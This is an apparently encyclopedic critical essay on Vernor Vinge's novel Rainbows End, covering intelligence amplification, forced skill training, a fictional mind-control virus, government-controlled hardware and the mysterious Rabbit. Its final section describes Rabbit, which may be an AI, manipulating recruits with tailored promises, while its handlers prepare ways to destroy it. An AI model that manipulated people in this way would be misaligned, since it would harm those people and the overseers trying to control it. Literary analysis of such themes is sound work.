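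In a reply under the same title, Eugen Leitl (2002) objected that a display can show the wearer a great deal, but eye movements, gestures and speech send very little back. He agreed that augmented reality could help with particular tasks and with recall, but did not think it would make anyone much cleverer. He thought Yudkowsky's point about young brains would apply to deeply invasive implants, which he did not expect to see on the market within twenty years.

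Early practice probably explains the children's speed with menus and gestures, but it doesn't explain how they think of a proof, which is hard even with a perfect interface.

Juan's pills, however, deal with the bottleneck that Leitl described. They let him remember huge blocks of data, and his clothing attaches numbered markers to everything he sees. To send a block back to the computer, he only has to give its number. Six digits are enough to identify any one of a million blocks, whatever its size. Without the drug, he would have to describe the block or search for it.

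Juan uses this method to read the nodes' pictures, which arrive in a format he doesn't know. He remembers which parts of his own goggle video show the same places, and gives the numbers of those parts to his clothing. The clothing compares his video with the nodes' data and works out the format, much as a codebreaker can deduce a cipher from a message and its encrypted copy. Miri says this took him fifteen seconds and accuses him of calling Bertie. Later Juan combines the radar echoes with radio signals passing between two nodes to make a picture of a mouse inside solid rock.

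It isn't clear that either feat needs a changed brain. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second is only 18,000 pictures, and a powerful wearable could compare the unknown data with all of them. Juan saves the time it would take to tell the machine what to do. When he works out that the mice's chamber has enough ventilation for a fire, he tells Miri that her expensive clothes could do the calculation in an instant. She answers that she would have needed five minutes to set up the problem.

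The programming exam is harder to judge. The language, Regna 5, took students three years at a technical school when Juan's father learned it. Juan spends a couple of hours with the manuals, does one exercise and has a top mark by noon. The exam doesn't test the judgement a programmer gets from three years of practice, and someone with a perfect memory and a searchable manual might well pass a single exercise without it.

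Finney's complaint that the drug has no scientific grounding still holds. Vinge describes what it does but says little about how it works, except that it came from Juan's own medical data. It would work on perhaps one person in a thousand, so it can't explain the abilities of a whole year of pupils. It also makes Juan's mind go blank, sometimes so completely that he forgets his own name. But Finney may have been too confident that most of the other children took nothing. When Annette conjures up old film clips as easily as other people talk, Juan wonders whether there are other kinds of blue pill.

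### Is it cheating to use the tools?

Leitl had said that people with augmented reality would do little better on an intelligence test unless they cheated. Samantha Atkins (2002) questioned the word "cheated" and argued that a test should measure people with whatever means they always have with them. If the tools are part of the person, using them is no more cheating than using memorised facts.

This is also the best reply to Finney. It doesn't matter how much of a proof is in Juan's head if Juan and his clothing can reliably produce one. The unlimited project works on the same principle, since the school judges a team largely by what it can earn. Bertie makes the argument more crudely when he hints that he cheated in mathematics. He says that if nobody catches him, the whole idea of isolated skills is just academic talk. But Bertie's answers came from other people, who may not be willing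 or able to help next time.

Atkins's standard depends on the tools being available. There is no network at Torrey Pines, and Juan finds its absence worse than an itch he can't scratch. He can use only what he has stored, which includes enough natural history to identify the mice's tracks but almost nothing about films, although Miri's theory is about a film. The children still have the computers in their clothing, so the night is a fair test of what a child can do with a computer but no network. They do well, thanks to Miri's preparation, the Marine Corps equipment and Juan's memory. The unaided exam would take away the computers too, but Vinge never shows it, so the story gives no evidence of what these children could do without either.

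### Children ahead of their parents

Finney described a society in which younger people are more competent and even the eighth-graders fear the fifth-graders. The only evidence for this fear is a remark that older pupils stay off the younger ones' ground and don't mix with them. That could reflect fear or ordinary schoolyard pride.

The gap between children and adults is much clearer. Miri and Juan laugh at having to tap on keyboards "like the adults". The school's motto is about trying hard not to become obsolete, and the pupils assume it refers mainly to the teachers. The staff have to keep revising the exams because the available experts and technology keep changing. Mr Alcalde ignores the ghosts pupils draw around him in assembly, as long as the pupils keep straight faces. His authority rests partly on his power to decide which tools the children must do without.

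But the adults are capable too. Miri is convinced that her parents could overhear even a silent message inside their house. In the park, she uses maps from a local information service, the kind of business Juan's mother runs. William remembers to bring jackets and a torch. While the children search the rock with radar, he sweeps away the pine needles and finds where the mice went in, and he is the one who guesses that Juan is on drugs. The children are ahead mainly in using new interfaces and learning new tools.

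Vinge and Yudkowsky had discussed young users before the novella appeared, in an online chat apparently from June 1999 and published by the science fiction website Event Horizon. In his January 2002 notice, Garcia wrote that their exchange had amusingly anticipated the story's young experts, but he did not report what either of them had said.

Juan's father, Luis, suffers most from the change. His parents made great sacrifices so that he could become a software engineer. He spent three years learning Regna 5, which earned him a salary for about two. He has since given up, and wanders around the house watching soap operas in his lenses. Juan's mother has survived by doing hundreds of small jobs that depend on knowing San Diego County. She wants Juan to consider similar work, but he thinks it is a dead end. Juan takes the pills because he is determined not to end up like his father. By the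 time he masters Regna 5, nobody needs it any more. He plans to keep learning whatever comes next just as quickly, which would mean years of taking a drug that already leaves gaps in his mind.

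## Robert Gu's recovery and forced learning

Juan could stop taking his pills if he accepted losing their benefits, but several adults in *Rainbows End* live with changes they cannot stop. Doctors have rebuilt much of Robert Gu's body and brain, and the army has forced a foreign language into the librarian Carlos Rivera. These changes belong to the biological route in Vinge's 1993 essay, and he makes them much less predictable than lenses and networked clothing.

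### A cure that depends on luck

Robert, who is 75, weighed 80 pounds and hardly responded to anyone when the medical school of the University of California, San Francisco, took him on for a new Alzheimer's treatment. As the treatment starts to work, he mistakes his granddaughter Miri for his little sister Cara, who died in 2006 at the age of 51 (chapter 2). He recognises his son Bob a week after being sure he is too young to have a son.

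Robert Gu's doctors restore some ability almost every day, because they think a gradual return will disturb him less. They grow new cells in his retinas, make his bones as good as a fifty-year-old's and start to reinforce his nerves. He also responds fully to a skin treatment that works on fewer than one person in a thousand, which leaves him looking about seventeen. But his joints ache, he moves in jerks, and most of his taste buds are dead.

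Reed Weber, the physician's assistant who looks after Robert, calls modern medicine "a minefield made in heaven" (chapter 3). Doctors can cure most Alzheimer's but can do little about strokes, some cancers and some kinds of osteoporosis. Robert happened to have treatable diseases. Doctors also reversed his former wife Lena's Parkinson's disease, but her rare form of osteoporosis keeps her in a wheelchair (chapter 13).

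Sellar (2008), in *Rainbows End, by Vernor Vinge*, praised this unevenness. Sellar, a former student of Vinge's, thought too many stories made life extension easy, often by copying a mind into a computer.

### The other returning students

Robert joins the Adult Education students at Fairmont High, who give a biased picture of what the treatments can do. Juan reasons that old people who recover both their health and their skills are rich and famous, and don't need to go back to school (chapter 4).

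Winston Blount never had dementia and his mind is sound, but medicine has left him looking very old. He was a dean at the University of California, San Diego, until 2012 and expected to become its chancellor, but the university pushed him into retirement. He refused to wear a computer because he thought it "a demeaning fad", and he now says this mistake did him great harm (chapter 5). After four semesters at Fairmont he has lenses and a public résumé but still no job. He wants to be an administrator again, and Chumlig warns him that administration has changed a lot.

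Xiu Xiang never had dementia either. She has doctorates in physics and electrical engineering, and she designed the secure hardware that the novel's computers depend on. After she retired, her skills went out of date, her girlfriend died, and she no longer had the energy to care. Treatment has restored the energy, and perhaps the intelligence, she had at sixty. But she gets stuck on the third line of a description of a modern component, because no treatment for ageing could update her decades-old knowledge.

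Juan shows Xiu Xiang that she can build things from parts she doesn't fully understand, which she first finds humiliating, like playing with children's blocks. By chapter 14 she is finishing the equivalent of a student's semester project every day and humming as she works. She and Robert learn to use wearable computers with the same brand of beginner's clothes, and she learns more slowly than he does. But she is much happier, because she can still do a version of the work she loved, while Robert wants a talent that nobody at the school can teach. Blount wants a position, which only other people can give him.

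### The lost poetry and the new gift

Robert used to solve problems in his poems by sleeping on them. He still wakes with ideas, including some for "Secrets of the One Who Came Back", an addition to his most famous work. He can plan the poem down to its blocks of verse, but he can't find the words. One morning he wakes instead with a proof for one of the harder exercises in a children's introduction to finite geometry (chapter 3).

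A hostile 2012 review on the website Fourmilab described what Robert lost as an oblique way of looking at the world. In the novel, however, he has plenty of ideas and thinks he has lost "the music in the words" (chapter 7).

It is hard to tell how much of his talent Robert has lost. In chapter 6 he recites 300 words about the land around the school, and Juan stops noticing the words and seems to smell the dry reeds. Robert wrote the piece the night before and considers it a cliché. He enjoys the applause, but the next morning he becomes certain that Blount was mocking him and that his talent is gone. Vinge points out that Robert has no new evidence for this. Juan knows little about poetry and Robert is panicking, so neither is a good judge. Colin Harvey, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, considered the piece a shadow of Robert's best work but still noteworthy. By chapter 12 Robert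 suspects that he is now no better a poet than Blount, whose literary ambitions he ridiculed until Blount left Stanford.

Robert's new gift is easier to judge. In chapter 8 he grows angry that every device he finds is a sealed box. Xiang has been working on a transport tray, a board with tiny grooves that slide objects along, and has warped it to increase its force. Robert bends it further, plugs it into the mains, pours in metal beads and fires them into the bonnet of a parked car. He cuts out a panel in less than ten seconds, without a computer's help, and finds more sealed boxes inside. When Xiang gently says that he is worse off than she is, he insults her and walks away.

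Robert doesn't value this ability. When Juan admires it, Robert asks what use it is to do "what any child can do already". He has a point, since Juan got the same answer about Robert's clock from an old program. A natural gift is worth less when easily available tools do the same job, and Robert's gift starts to lead to work only when he applies it to network delays near the end of the novel.

Reviewers disagree about why Robert lost his talent for poetry. Sellar attributes the loss to the treatment, while Strange Horizons attributes it to the disease. If Sellar is right, Robert exchanged one talent for another without being asked; otherwise, the doctors simply failed to restore everything. Miri's friend Jin, whose parents are psychiatrists, also blames the disease and thinks that much of Robert was dead before the doctors reached him (chapter 10). Rabbit later promises to give the poetry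 back, which persuades Robert that the loss might not be permanent.

### Just-in-Time Training

Just-in-Time Training (JITT) forces a working skill into a brain within days. In chapter 10, a girl who looks about ten describes its effect on her great-great-aunt, an account executive who lost her job when her skills fell behind. The aunt found other work, but that also became obsolete, and she lived with a relative for twelve years. Then a clinic gave her the skills of an advertising manager in 48 hours. She lives well as long as she keeps taking upgrades, and she seems happy, but she cries a lot.

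The girl is a doubtful witness, since she briefly sprouts rabbit ears and Miri later wonders who is behind the image. But the girl's story fits what happens to the two characters whose training matters most to the plot. Miri answers that JITT is illegal and doesn't want to discuss it, perhaps because of her own mother's work. James Pulizzi, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, compares JITT to downloading knowledge into the brain, which conveys its speed but makes it sound harmless.

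Vinge gives a reason why people might take such a risk even though everybody can look things up. In chapter 4, Juan thinks about asking for help on an online genetics forum. Transcription copies DNA into RNA, and translation uses RNA to build a protein. Someone who thought one was a type of the other could waste months on the forum, because he wouldn't know enough to ask a sensible question or recognise a good answer. Chumlig's remedy is ordinary study, but an army that suddenly needs interpreters may not have years to teach them Mandarin, and an intelligence service may have even less time to understand a new weapon.

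Carlos Rivera, an army translator during a war, is now in his thirties and works at the university library. He drops Mandarin words into English sentences and sometimes switches languages completely. When Tommie Parker asks him how Robert got past security, Rivera says in Mandarin that he doesn't know, and Parker has to tell him which language he is speaking (chapter 12). He also has seizures. The army's training succeeded in making him a translator, but he still has the damage it caused long after the army stopped needing him.

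Alice Gu has gone through the process repeatedly. Amazing Stories' *Award Winners* describes her as having her mind reprogrammed for each new threat to the United States. In chapter 2 she stands in for an American official in Jakarta and moves easily between Bahasa, Mandarin and a simplified English. By chapter 9 she is preparing to audit the security of the San Diego biology laboratories. Either job would normally take years of preparation. Alfred Vaz has no doubt she would find his hidden project there, and he believes she has done more than almost anyone to keep the world safe. One person who holds all this knowledge might notice a connection that a team of specialists pooling it would miss.

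Alice shows the strain early. Robert remembers her as a diplomat whose composure he could never break, but now she only imitates that composure (chapter 3). She comes home from the base irritable and short of sleep. Vaz plans a virus to exploit her particular weakness (chapter 9), so her later collapse doesn't show what JITT does by itself. But he can only plan it because the training has already made her vulnerable. She later returns to training against her family's wishes. Russ Allbery, reviewing the novel in 2007, complained that her story "goes mysteriously nowhere". It does lack a resolution, but her return is still disturbing, since she must know the harm the training does better than anyone else in the family.

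### What people can take off

At dinner in chapter 3, Miri takes out a contact lens to show Robert. It loses power and turns white, but soon recovers after she puts it back in. Alice suggests she get a fresh one. In the library, Rivera changes his black T-shirt to white so the paper dust will show less, but he can't choose to stop speaking Mandarin.

Ordinary learning is hard to remove too, but a woman who grew up speaking Mandarin can decide when to speak it. Forced training has weakened that control in Rivera. It also creates a problem when skills go out of date, because someone trained through JITT for a job that is now obsolete must keep the old training and risk another round on top of it. A programmer, by contrast, can delete an old program, and Miri can throw away an old lens. In a world where people may be able to earn a living from a programming language for only two years, one round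 of training would seldom be enough.

People who are free to take off a tool can still suffer for doing so, even if nobody alters their brains. Blount went without a wearable for years, and that helped end his career.

### Whether the same man came back

Robert remembers his childhood home, his marriage and his career, but he would not accept that these memories are enough to make him the same man. When Weber asks whether he used to be a professor, Robert thinks of himself as a poet, and in the desert he decides that the most important thing about him is broken (chapters 3 and 8).

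Robert's family judge him by his character. Bob watches his father recover and thinks of a Western called *The Return of the SOB*. Lena found Robert easier to live with for about a year of his dementia, but she expected the cure to bring back "the monster", so she had Bob spread false reports of her death. In chapter 13 Miri, drawing on Jin's idea, suggests to Lena that the cruel part of Robert might have died as well. Lena isn't persuaded, because Xiang has just described how Robert stole her project.

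Chapter 7 offers some evidence for Miri's side. Robert calls her a "fat, brainless brat", and she runs upstairs in tears. He remembers the rush of pleasure he felt at fifteen when he crushed his sister's confidence. He stands waiting to feel it again, and the scene ends there, apparently because he doesn't. He still knows how to hurt people and does it by habit, but he may no longer enjoy it. Lena believes the force of his poems came from the same hurtfulness. If she is right, the same injury could have caused him to lose both the pleasure and his gift for poetry.

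In the last part of his 1993 essay, Vinge asked a similar question about a much larger mind. He argued that a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. To live indefinitely it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have for "the soul that it was originally". He assumed that the later being would contain everything the earlier one had been, and much more. Robert doesn't fit that assumption, because he has gained one ability and lost another. At first he has too much fellow-feeling for his former self, and he spends his days trying to become that man again and despising the abilities he has now.

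Vinge also suggested in the essay that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. Robert has largely recovered all three, but he would not call himself whole. The essay also describes minds that could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Alice is a crude human version of this, because her employers reshape her for each assignment, and Robert can already see that she comes home different from the woman he remembers.

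These scenes cast doubt on the essay's assumption that growth only adds to a mind. They don't show that a greatly enlarged mind would lose touch with its past, because Robert is recovering from an illness, Alice is injured, and neither is superhuman.

### Critics on Robert's reform

Harvey, in Strange Horizons, considered Robert to be Vinge's finest creation and thought he began to change when he faced losing his remaining family. Chapter 8 supports this timing. Bob orders Robert out of the house by the end of the semester and tells him his savings are gone and none of his old friends will take him in. Soon afterwards Robert telephones Juan, whom he had called a young fool, and offers to help the boy with his writing. In chapter 11 he cancels a lesson with Juan and feels embarrassed, which is new for him.

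Allbery found Robert's change unconvincing. He agreed that the novel contained experiences that might change such a man, but he thought Vinge rarely showed enough of Robert's thoughts to connect them to the change. Robert's decency at the end seemed to him to be the man's real character, and his cruelty at the start a temporary lapse. The complaint is fair about the pace of the change, but Allbery missed some connections, such as the scene with Miri and the embarrassment over Juan. Amazing Stories counted Robert's redemption among several strands that never came together.

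In *Birthday Review*, first written in 2006, Horton (2018) found the characters believable but asked whether Robert had really changed. Robert's later actions give evidence for both answers. Hoping to get his poetry back, he helps Rabbit in a way that harms Alice, but he also loses most of an arm saving Miri.

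## Mind control and controlled hardware: the novel's argument about security

The virus that Alfred Vaz prepares for Alice comes out of a much larger project, which he hopes will let him control what whole populations believe. He thinks free and capable people will eventually destroy civilisation unless somebody supervises them. Governments in *Rainbows End* fear the same outcome and have already given themselves control of nearly every computer chip. James Pulizzi, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes Vaz's project as a step from controlling people's machines to controlling their brains.

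### The nougat test

In the prologue Vinge describes a field test of You-Gotta-Believe-Me (YGBM) technology, the novel's term for irresistible persuasion. Vaz starts with a Pseudomimivirus, a virus with an exceptionally large genome. A cult called New Sunrise had turned one into a deadly plague in 2017, and weakened descendants still circulate. Vaz's strain causes almost no symptoms, and health officials report it on 18 July as a routine sighting.

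The trigger comes on 20 September, at a football match between Greece and Pakistan in Lahore. At half-time a dating service's advertisement appears briefly, with a distracting pattern of intersecting lines behind it. The pattern makes people who have had the July virus crave honeyed nougat. A 30-second advertisement for nougat, also shown at half-time, gives everyone an innocent explanation for the jump in sales three minutes after it airs.

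The craving appears only in people exposed to both the virus and the dating advertisement. Someone who studied the two separately would find only a harmless infection and a badly designed picture. Marketing analysts notice the sales within the hour, but by evening most people have decided that the sales are a coincidence. This is a sensible conclusion in a world that records so much, because people who watch a trillion things will see a million one-in-a-million coincidences.

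Günberk Braun is then reorganising the European Center for Defense Against Disease, because hobbyists had spotted a different Pseudomimivirus on 23 July before its own specialists did. He has been setting the staff surprise exercises, and on a whim he has them investigate the nougat sales. They think of half a million possible tests. If one test in a thousand gave a false alarm, that would produce 500 false leads, so they have to check each promising result with a narrower test:

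1. They show the nougat advertisement to small groups, and it has no effect.
2. They try the other half-time advertisements. The one for the dating service occasionally makes somebody want nougat.
3. They show that advertisement to people with antibodies to the 23 July virus, who react no more strongly than anyone else.
4. They show it to people who caught the 18 July virus, and these people crave nougat.

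The occasional reactions in the second step presumably came from people who had caught the July virus without knowing it.

Braun at first fears a weapon that infects people quietly and blinds or kills them later, one at a time by email or by the billion through a broadcast. His analysts then conclude that the craving itself was an essential part of the test. When Braun consults Vaz, Vaz has to agree with the analysts to seem helpful. He points out that a weapon meant to blind or kill would not need to produce anything as precise as a desire for one kind of sweet, and that whoever booked the nougat advertisement knew in advance what people would crave (chapter 1).

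The test is still a long way from mind control. Wendy Grossman, in a Guardian article quoted by Boing Boing (2006), wrote that the attack made its victims willing to obey orders, but the test only made them want nougat. Vaz expects to need another year or so to control more complicated thoughts. A belief would be harder to implant than a craving that only has to last until someone reaches a shop, because it has to survive arguments and guide people in situations Vaz has not foreseen. In chapter 10 Miri remembers her father Bob's account of the Chinese army's earlier use of persuasive drugs in Myanmar. The drugs had worked in the laboratory, but in the field they achieved less than good propaganda would have. Bob blamed the difficulty of delivering them. Vaz has solved that problem, but Miri also thinks that people have evolved to resist suggestion, and a craving for sweets doesn't show that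 he can overcome this resistance.

### Vaz's argument

After the meeting in Barcelona, Vaz visits the old fortress on Montjuïc and looks down at the freight harbour. His reasoning there amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. A modern country prospers by having hundreds of millions of educated, creative people and giving them "credible freedom".
2. The discoveries these people make keep lowering the cost of mass killing.
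3. Ordinary security cannot keep up with this for ever.
4. Therefore someone responsible must control what people believe.

Vinge gives little reason to doubt that creative people make the novel's rich countries rich. But the word "credible" leaves open how free these people are. In chapter 4, three pupils at a rival school win IBM fellowships that will pay for their whole education. In return, IBM will always take a percentage of what they earn, even if they never work there. Vaz assumes, without giving a reason, that people under mind control would stay creative. If they only need to feel free, he could use YGBM to supply the feeling. But if they need to be able to question what they believe, mind control would destroy the creativity he wants to preserve.

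He has better evidence about weapons. In the twentieth century only a couple of countries could destroy the world. By 2000 dozens were close to having that ability, in the 2010s hate groups could kill on a huge scale, and now small criminal gangs can buy the means. Other characters have seen the results. Alice's parents and grandparents all died in Chicago (chapter 13), apparently in the nuclear attack Bob remembers in the next chapter, and Bob has just found nuclear weapons under an orphanage in Paraguay.

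Tommie Parker's search for a glue shows how somebody planning a massacre could get innocent people to make a component. He wants the glue to bind the library's shredded paper for a few months and then evaporate. It doesn't exist, so he suggests it on an ornamental gardening forum and finds some investors. A Japanese shrub society and a group of Argentine biologists are soon developing it, and he expects a litre in less than two weeks (chapter 15). The society and the biologists presumably don't know what he wants it for.

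But Vaz considers only how free people make weapons cheaper. They make defences cheaper too, as the hobbyists did when they spotted the July epidemic. Vaz has also added to the danger he set out to remove. He is a senior official who has secretly developed the novel's most frightening new weapon in one of the world's best laboratories, and by chapter 9 he can already use it to drive chosen victims mad.

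Some arithmetic supports Vinge's claim that security must eventually fail, although he doesn't set it out. Suppose ten governments can destroy civilisation, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year, for a total risk of about one in 1,000 a year. Now suppose ten million individuals gain the same power, and each has a one in a billion chance of using it in any year. Each person is 100,000 times safer than a government, but together they create a risk of 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century. To keep the total risk steady, security services would have to reduce the risk from each person as fast as the number of people with such weapons grew.

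Vaz is also right not to trust a few quiet years. Freight container inspections work well, and the world has not lost a city for more than five years. But even with a 10 per cent chance of losing one each year, the world would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through five years without a loss. Braun's discovery of the nougat test depended heavily on luck, and he then took his evidence to Vaz, who most wanted to hide it.

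Vaz's own career suggests another way to lower the risk. When hate groups gained the means of mass killing, he and others helped prevent disaster by dealing with the groups' legitimate grievances. He doesn't explain why this would fail now. He could reasonably answer that some cults want to kill everyone, so no government could settle with them.

Vaz's argument is weakest at its last step, where he assumes that he should be the one in control. He wants to put the world under "adult supervision", first by controlling the people around him and then by infecting whole populations and broadcasting a few images that everyone will see. Yet he deceives his allies, decides to injure Alice although he admires her, and knows that his own government would probably call him a traitor. He is also confident that he can manage Rabbit, who turns up uninvited in his bombproof office in chapter 9. If Vaz controlled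 everyone's beliefs, nobody could tell him when he was making a mistake like that. Anyone who stole the technology would gain the same power, and Pulizzi notes that Rabbit wants it too.

Pulizzi is only partly right to credit Vaz's defeat to teenagers, old people and military officers, and to the free sharing of information that Vaz fears. Xiu Xiang and the Gus help to stop him, but the campus network has failed by then, and Bob's marines have to destroy the launcher. Free citizens contribute more to security than Vaz expected, but they still need soldiers. Vinge leaves Vaz's fate open, and Vaz presumably still knows how to make his virus.

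### The Secure Hardware Environment

The government that sends the marines can also access almost any machine through the Secure Hardware Environment (SHE). Xiang designed it and won the President's Medal for Secure Computation in 2010. According to Grossman's article, SHE reserves some bandwidth and a small part of every chip for official use. Manufacturers build it into new chips, so it spreads as people replace their equipment.

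A program cannot hide what it does from the chip that runs it. Encryption can protect a message in transit, but both people's wearables have to handle the readable text, and a reserved circuit in either one could copy it. The same circuit could block an instruction or issue one. Pulizzi gives an example that is not in the novel, in which a bank robber escapes in a driverless car. The Department of Homeland Security could stop the car, or lock the doors and send it to the police. In the novel, Bob tells his father that the military has an advantage over a billion clever teenagers because "down at the bottom we control all the hardware" (chapter 14).

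This control makes machines more complicated and harder to understand. Parker complains that the police live in every gadget, that somebody collects royalties on every keystroke, and that a flip-flop now takes ten thousand transistors (chapter 12). A flip-flop is a circuit that stores a single bit and needs at most a few dozen transistors. Xiang admits that her invention is partly to blame for the layers of "automated bureaucracy" between people and real things (chapter 13). The sealed boxes that enrage Robert in shop class are another example.

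The SHE works only if nobody makes chips without it. This helps explain why American troops shut down "moonshine fabs", or illegal chip factories, in Paraguay. Parker's laptop contains a Paraguayan chip that left the country just before the raids. He uses it to cut the library's sixth floor off from the network, including Homeland Security's monitoring, which is a national-security offence (chapter 15). His friends then use their privacy to plan a break-in at a biology laboratory, which is just what the monitoring is meant to prevent.

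People who use legal hardware also get away with a lot. When the Radner twins tamper with the localizers, Juan expects Homeland Security to notice and do nothing, because it is notorious for not sharing information with the police (chapter 4). The twins' freedom depends on the department's policy, which officials could change without altering any chips.

The SHE also doesn't give owners control of their own machines. Miri and a rival both take over the wearable of the graduate student Zulfikar Sharif, who puts up with it because cleaning his clothes would erase his work (chapters 14 and 15). Bob believes that such problems would be intolerable without the SHE, but doesn't say what it prevents. When Rabbit appears in Vaz's office, Vaz fears that Rabbit has broken the SHE, which would make all modern security suspect. His analysts take almost eighty hours to find the real cause, faulty software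 combined with careless settings (chapter 9). Because so much depends on one system, its failure would be catastrophic, and even an intelligence agency can't quickly tell whether it has failed.

### Hiding facts under lies

People who cannot stop others from collecting facts about them can surround those facts with lies. The Friends of Privacy, a group that calls itself a "vandal charity", does this across the network. In chapter 3 Robert searches for his former wife Lena and finds contradictory accounts of her death, only some of which agree with what Bob has told him. Bob spread false reports for Lena through the Friends (chapter 13).

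If a search turns up ten equally convincing accounts and only one is true, the searcher has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly, and every new lie lowers the odds. The usual remedy is to look for an account that several independent sources support, but agreement means little if one hidden person has supplied all the sources. Louise Chumlig discusses ways of seeing through the Friends' lies in her class (chapter 7). When Parker discovers that the San Diego laboratories' security system will accept Alice's biometric data, he knows that the network is full of disinformation, but he trusts the result because so many sources agree. Robert finds it too convenient and thinks of the Mysterious Stranger, the name by which he knows Rabbit (chapter 15).

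The Friends mainly protect people from each other. A false report of Lena's death can fool Robert, but it would hardly fool an agency that could read her medical monitors. Governments also spread misinformation. After the Barcelona meeting, Braun has to do so to keep both his enemy and amateur investigators from learning what his analysts have found (chapter 1). The amateurs had noticed the nougat sales before he did, so he is misleading people who might have helped him.

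Other defences cover only small areas. Barcelona has laws against snooping by the police and the public, and Rabbit guesses that this is one reason the spies chose to meet there. The Gu family has a commercial bug trap in its front hall, which it needs partly to catch devices sent by children. The previous semester, pupils had released tiny spider-like cameras that crawled up girls' skirts (chapter 14).

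### The illusion of freedom

Vinge explained the thinking behind the SHE in his closing keynote at the 2006 Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference in Washington, which Grossman reported in The Guardian's *Big Brother takes a controlling interest in chips* (2006). Vinge assumed that the world would avoid a great physical disaster and that trends in computing would continue. He added a third trend, "the great conspiracy against human freedom". Nobody has to organise this conspiracy. Grossman cited the novelist Doris Lessing's remark that barons on opposite sides of a river don't need to be in league if their interests coincide. Police, tax collectors, defence agencies and copyright owners all have reasons to want control of hardware, and engineers may provide it because they find the technology exciting.

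In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Mike Godwin after the conference, Vinge had the same fear as Vaz, that technology might one day let anyone "having a bad hair day" devastate a continent. Vaz uses the same phrase in the novel. But Vinge thought nuclear war between countries was the more likely way for civilisation to end. Vaz trusts the great powers to have more sense. If Vinge was right, they are a greater danger than the individuals Vaz fears.

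Vinge also gave Godwin a reason for hope. Governments need millions of happy, creative people to keep the economy going, so they have an interest in giving those people at least the illusion of freedom. But these people are more diverse, resourceful and even coordinated than any government, and networks make them more so. Vinge suggested that the illusion might therefore have to be closer to real freedom than anything earlier societies had achieved.

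This is plausible for freedoms that people can test, such as whether they can publish an opinion or start a business. It is less convincing for surveillance, which people may not notice until somebody uses the results against them. Parker thinks people know about the SHE and have accepted it in exchange for safety (chapter 12). YGBM would undermine Vinge's argument completely, because a government has to offer something close to real freedom only while its citizens can recognise a fake, and Vaz is trying to take that ability away. His technology threatens freedom more than the SHE does, because people under surveillance can still object to it.

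Four years later, in his talk notes *Power to the people!*, Vinge (2010) gave another answer to the danger that Vaz sees. He described technological progress as a race between Breakers and Makers. The Breakers may be few, but breaking things is always easier than making them. Vinge thought the Makers might gain an edge from a "broad populism", a movement of tens of millions to billions of people from many backgrounds, held together by networks that quickly reward anyone who helps to solve a problem. He warned that if governments divided the network with barriers, a dangerous nationalism could grow instead.

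His main evidence was Wikipedia. Ten years earlier he would have expected vandals to cripple anything like it, and he found its success remarkable. The example shows that large numbers of volunteers can pay close attention to detail, which would help them notice an unusual disease or a strange jump in sales. It is much weaker evidence about weapons, because nobody can undo a plague the way an editor can restore a vandalised article in seconds.

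Pulizzi doubts the whole vision, finding Vinge's hopes about as plausible as libertarianism. He compares the productive illusion of freedom to the "free market", which he considers another useful fiction. He also objects that Vinge assumes people are fundamentally good in the aggregate, which "we should not bank on". Vinge did write in 2010 that the vast majority are good-hearted, but he relied at least as much on self-interest, expecting people to cooperate because it would benefit them. The harder problem for Vinge is that it may not matter much that most people are good if a few Breakers can do enough damage.

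Pulizzi also points out that citizens in Vinge's ideal society would police one another. Vinge told Godwin that the new populism would have an "automatic, preternatural vigilance". People living under it might have little to fear from their government and still have almost no privacy. Miri loves her grandfather and wants to help him, and in chapter 7 she has been watching him in the basement and checking his pulse without telling him.

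## Rabbit: a person, a program or a network

Nobody in *Rainbows End* finds out what Rabbit is, despite all the surveillance. Three intelligence services try before they hire it, and American investigators are still trying after its apparent destruction. Vinge gives readers a little more evidence than his characters have, including short scenes from Rabbit's point of view, but he leaves the question open. The answer matters for intelligence amplification because Rabbit may be the most capable mind in the stories. It could be a human with very good tools, a separate machine, or something made largely of people.

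### What the spies think they are hiring

In chapter 1 Vaz, Braun and Mitsuri want an expendable go-between who will shield them from the Americans. Rabbit comes well recommended. It has certificates that are hard to get, people with notable reputations have endorsed it, and it has managed research projects almost as complex as this one. While it sits on a café table in Barcelona with a tiny tea service, European analysts estimate the odds on three questions:

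- There is a 75 per cent chance that the mind behind the image is in North America.
- There is a 65 per cent chance that Rabbit is not sharing the whole plan with anyone else.
- There is a 95 per cent chance that it is not a tool of China or the United States.

If these estimates were independent, the chance of all three being right would be only 46 per cent. None of them concerns whether Rabbit is human. The estimate of its location assumes a single mind in one place, which would make little sense if Rabbit were spread across the network.

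Braun bets that Rabbit is a fourteen-year-old desperate to show off. He allows that it may be a "weaver of geniuses", someone who gets clever people to work together, but he doubts that it can run a secret operation. Vaz has searched hard for an agent who is only just good enough, and he privately considers Rabbit vain and inexperienced. The spies have also planted clues to make Rabbit think they are South American drug lords. Rabbit seems to believe this, and the first payment it demands is a long list of enhancement drugs. But in chapter 9 it appears in Vaz's office and tells him it has seen through all three of them, so the list may have been part of an act.

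Mitsuri asks her colleagues what will happen if Rabbit is much more competent than they think. It might take over the operation or join their enemy. She agrees to go ahead only if they prepare ways to destroy Rabbit and keep improving them as it makes progress. Her colleagues accept, although neither expects to need such a plan.

### A different offer for each person

Rabbit does much of its work through affiliances, chains of small contracts in which each person does part of a job, often without knowing who ordered the whole job. At the end of chapter 4, Vinge shows the upper links of one such chain. The giant lizard who hires Juan turns out to be his teacher, Louise Chumlig, much as in "Synthetic Serendipity", but in the novel she has an employer of her own. Rabbit complains that she interrupted Juan's search in class just as he was looking at someone interesting, evidently Robert Gu. Chumlig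 answers that she wants Juan to reach out to people but doesn't want him hurt.

Her motives are kind, but she is recruiting people for a break-in. Rabbit doesn't yet know the purpose of the job either. It is enjoying itself and expects to find out eventually.

Rabbit makes the people who matter most to the plan offers that money could not match. Rabbit promises Robert his poetry and Carlos Rivera a cure for the damage that forced language training did to him. Winston Blount accepts a promise too but will not tell the others what it is (chapter 26). Tommie Parker seems to need no promise, because he loves a plot. Rabbit had told Vaz that one recruit might join for the adventure while the others would want things that only rich nations could provide. Robert, who spent his life finding other people's weak points, later tells his son that he has never known anyone who could manipulate him as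 well as Rabbit (chapter 33).

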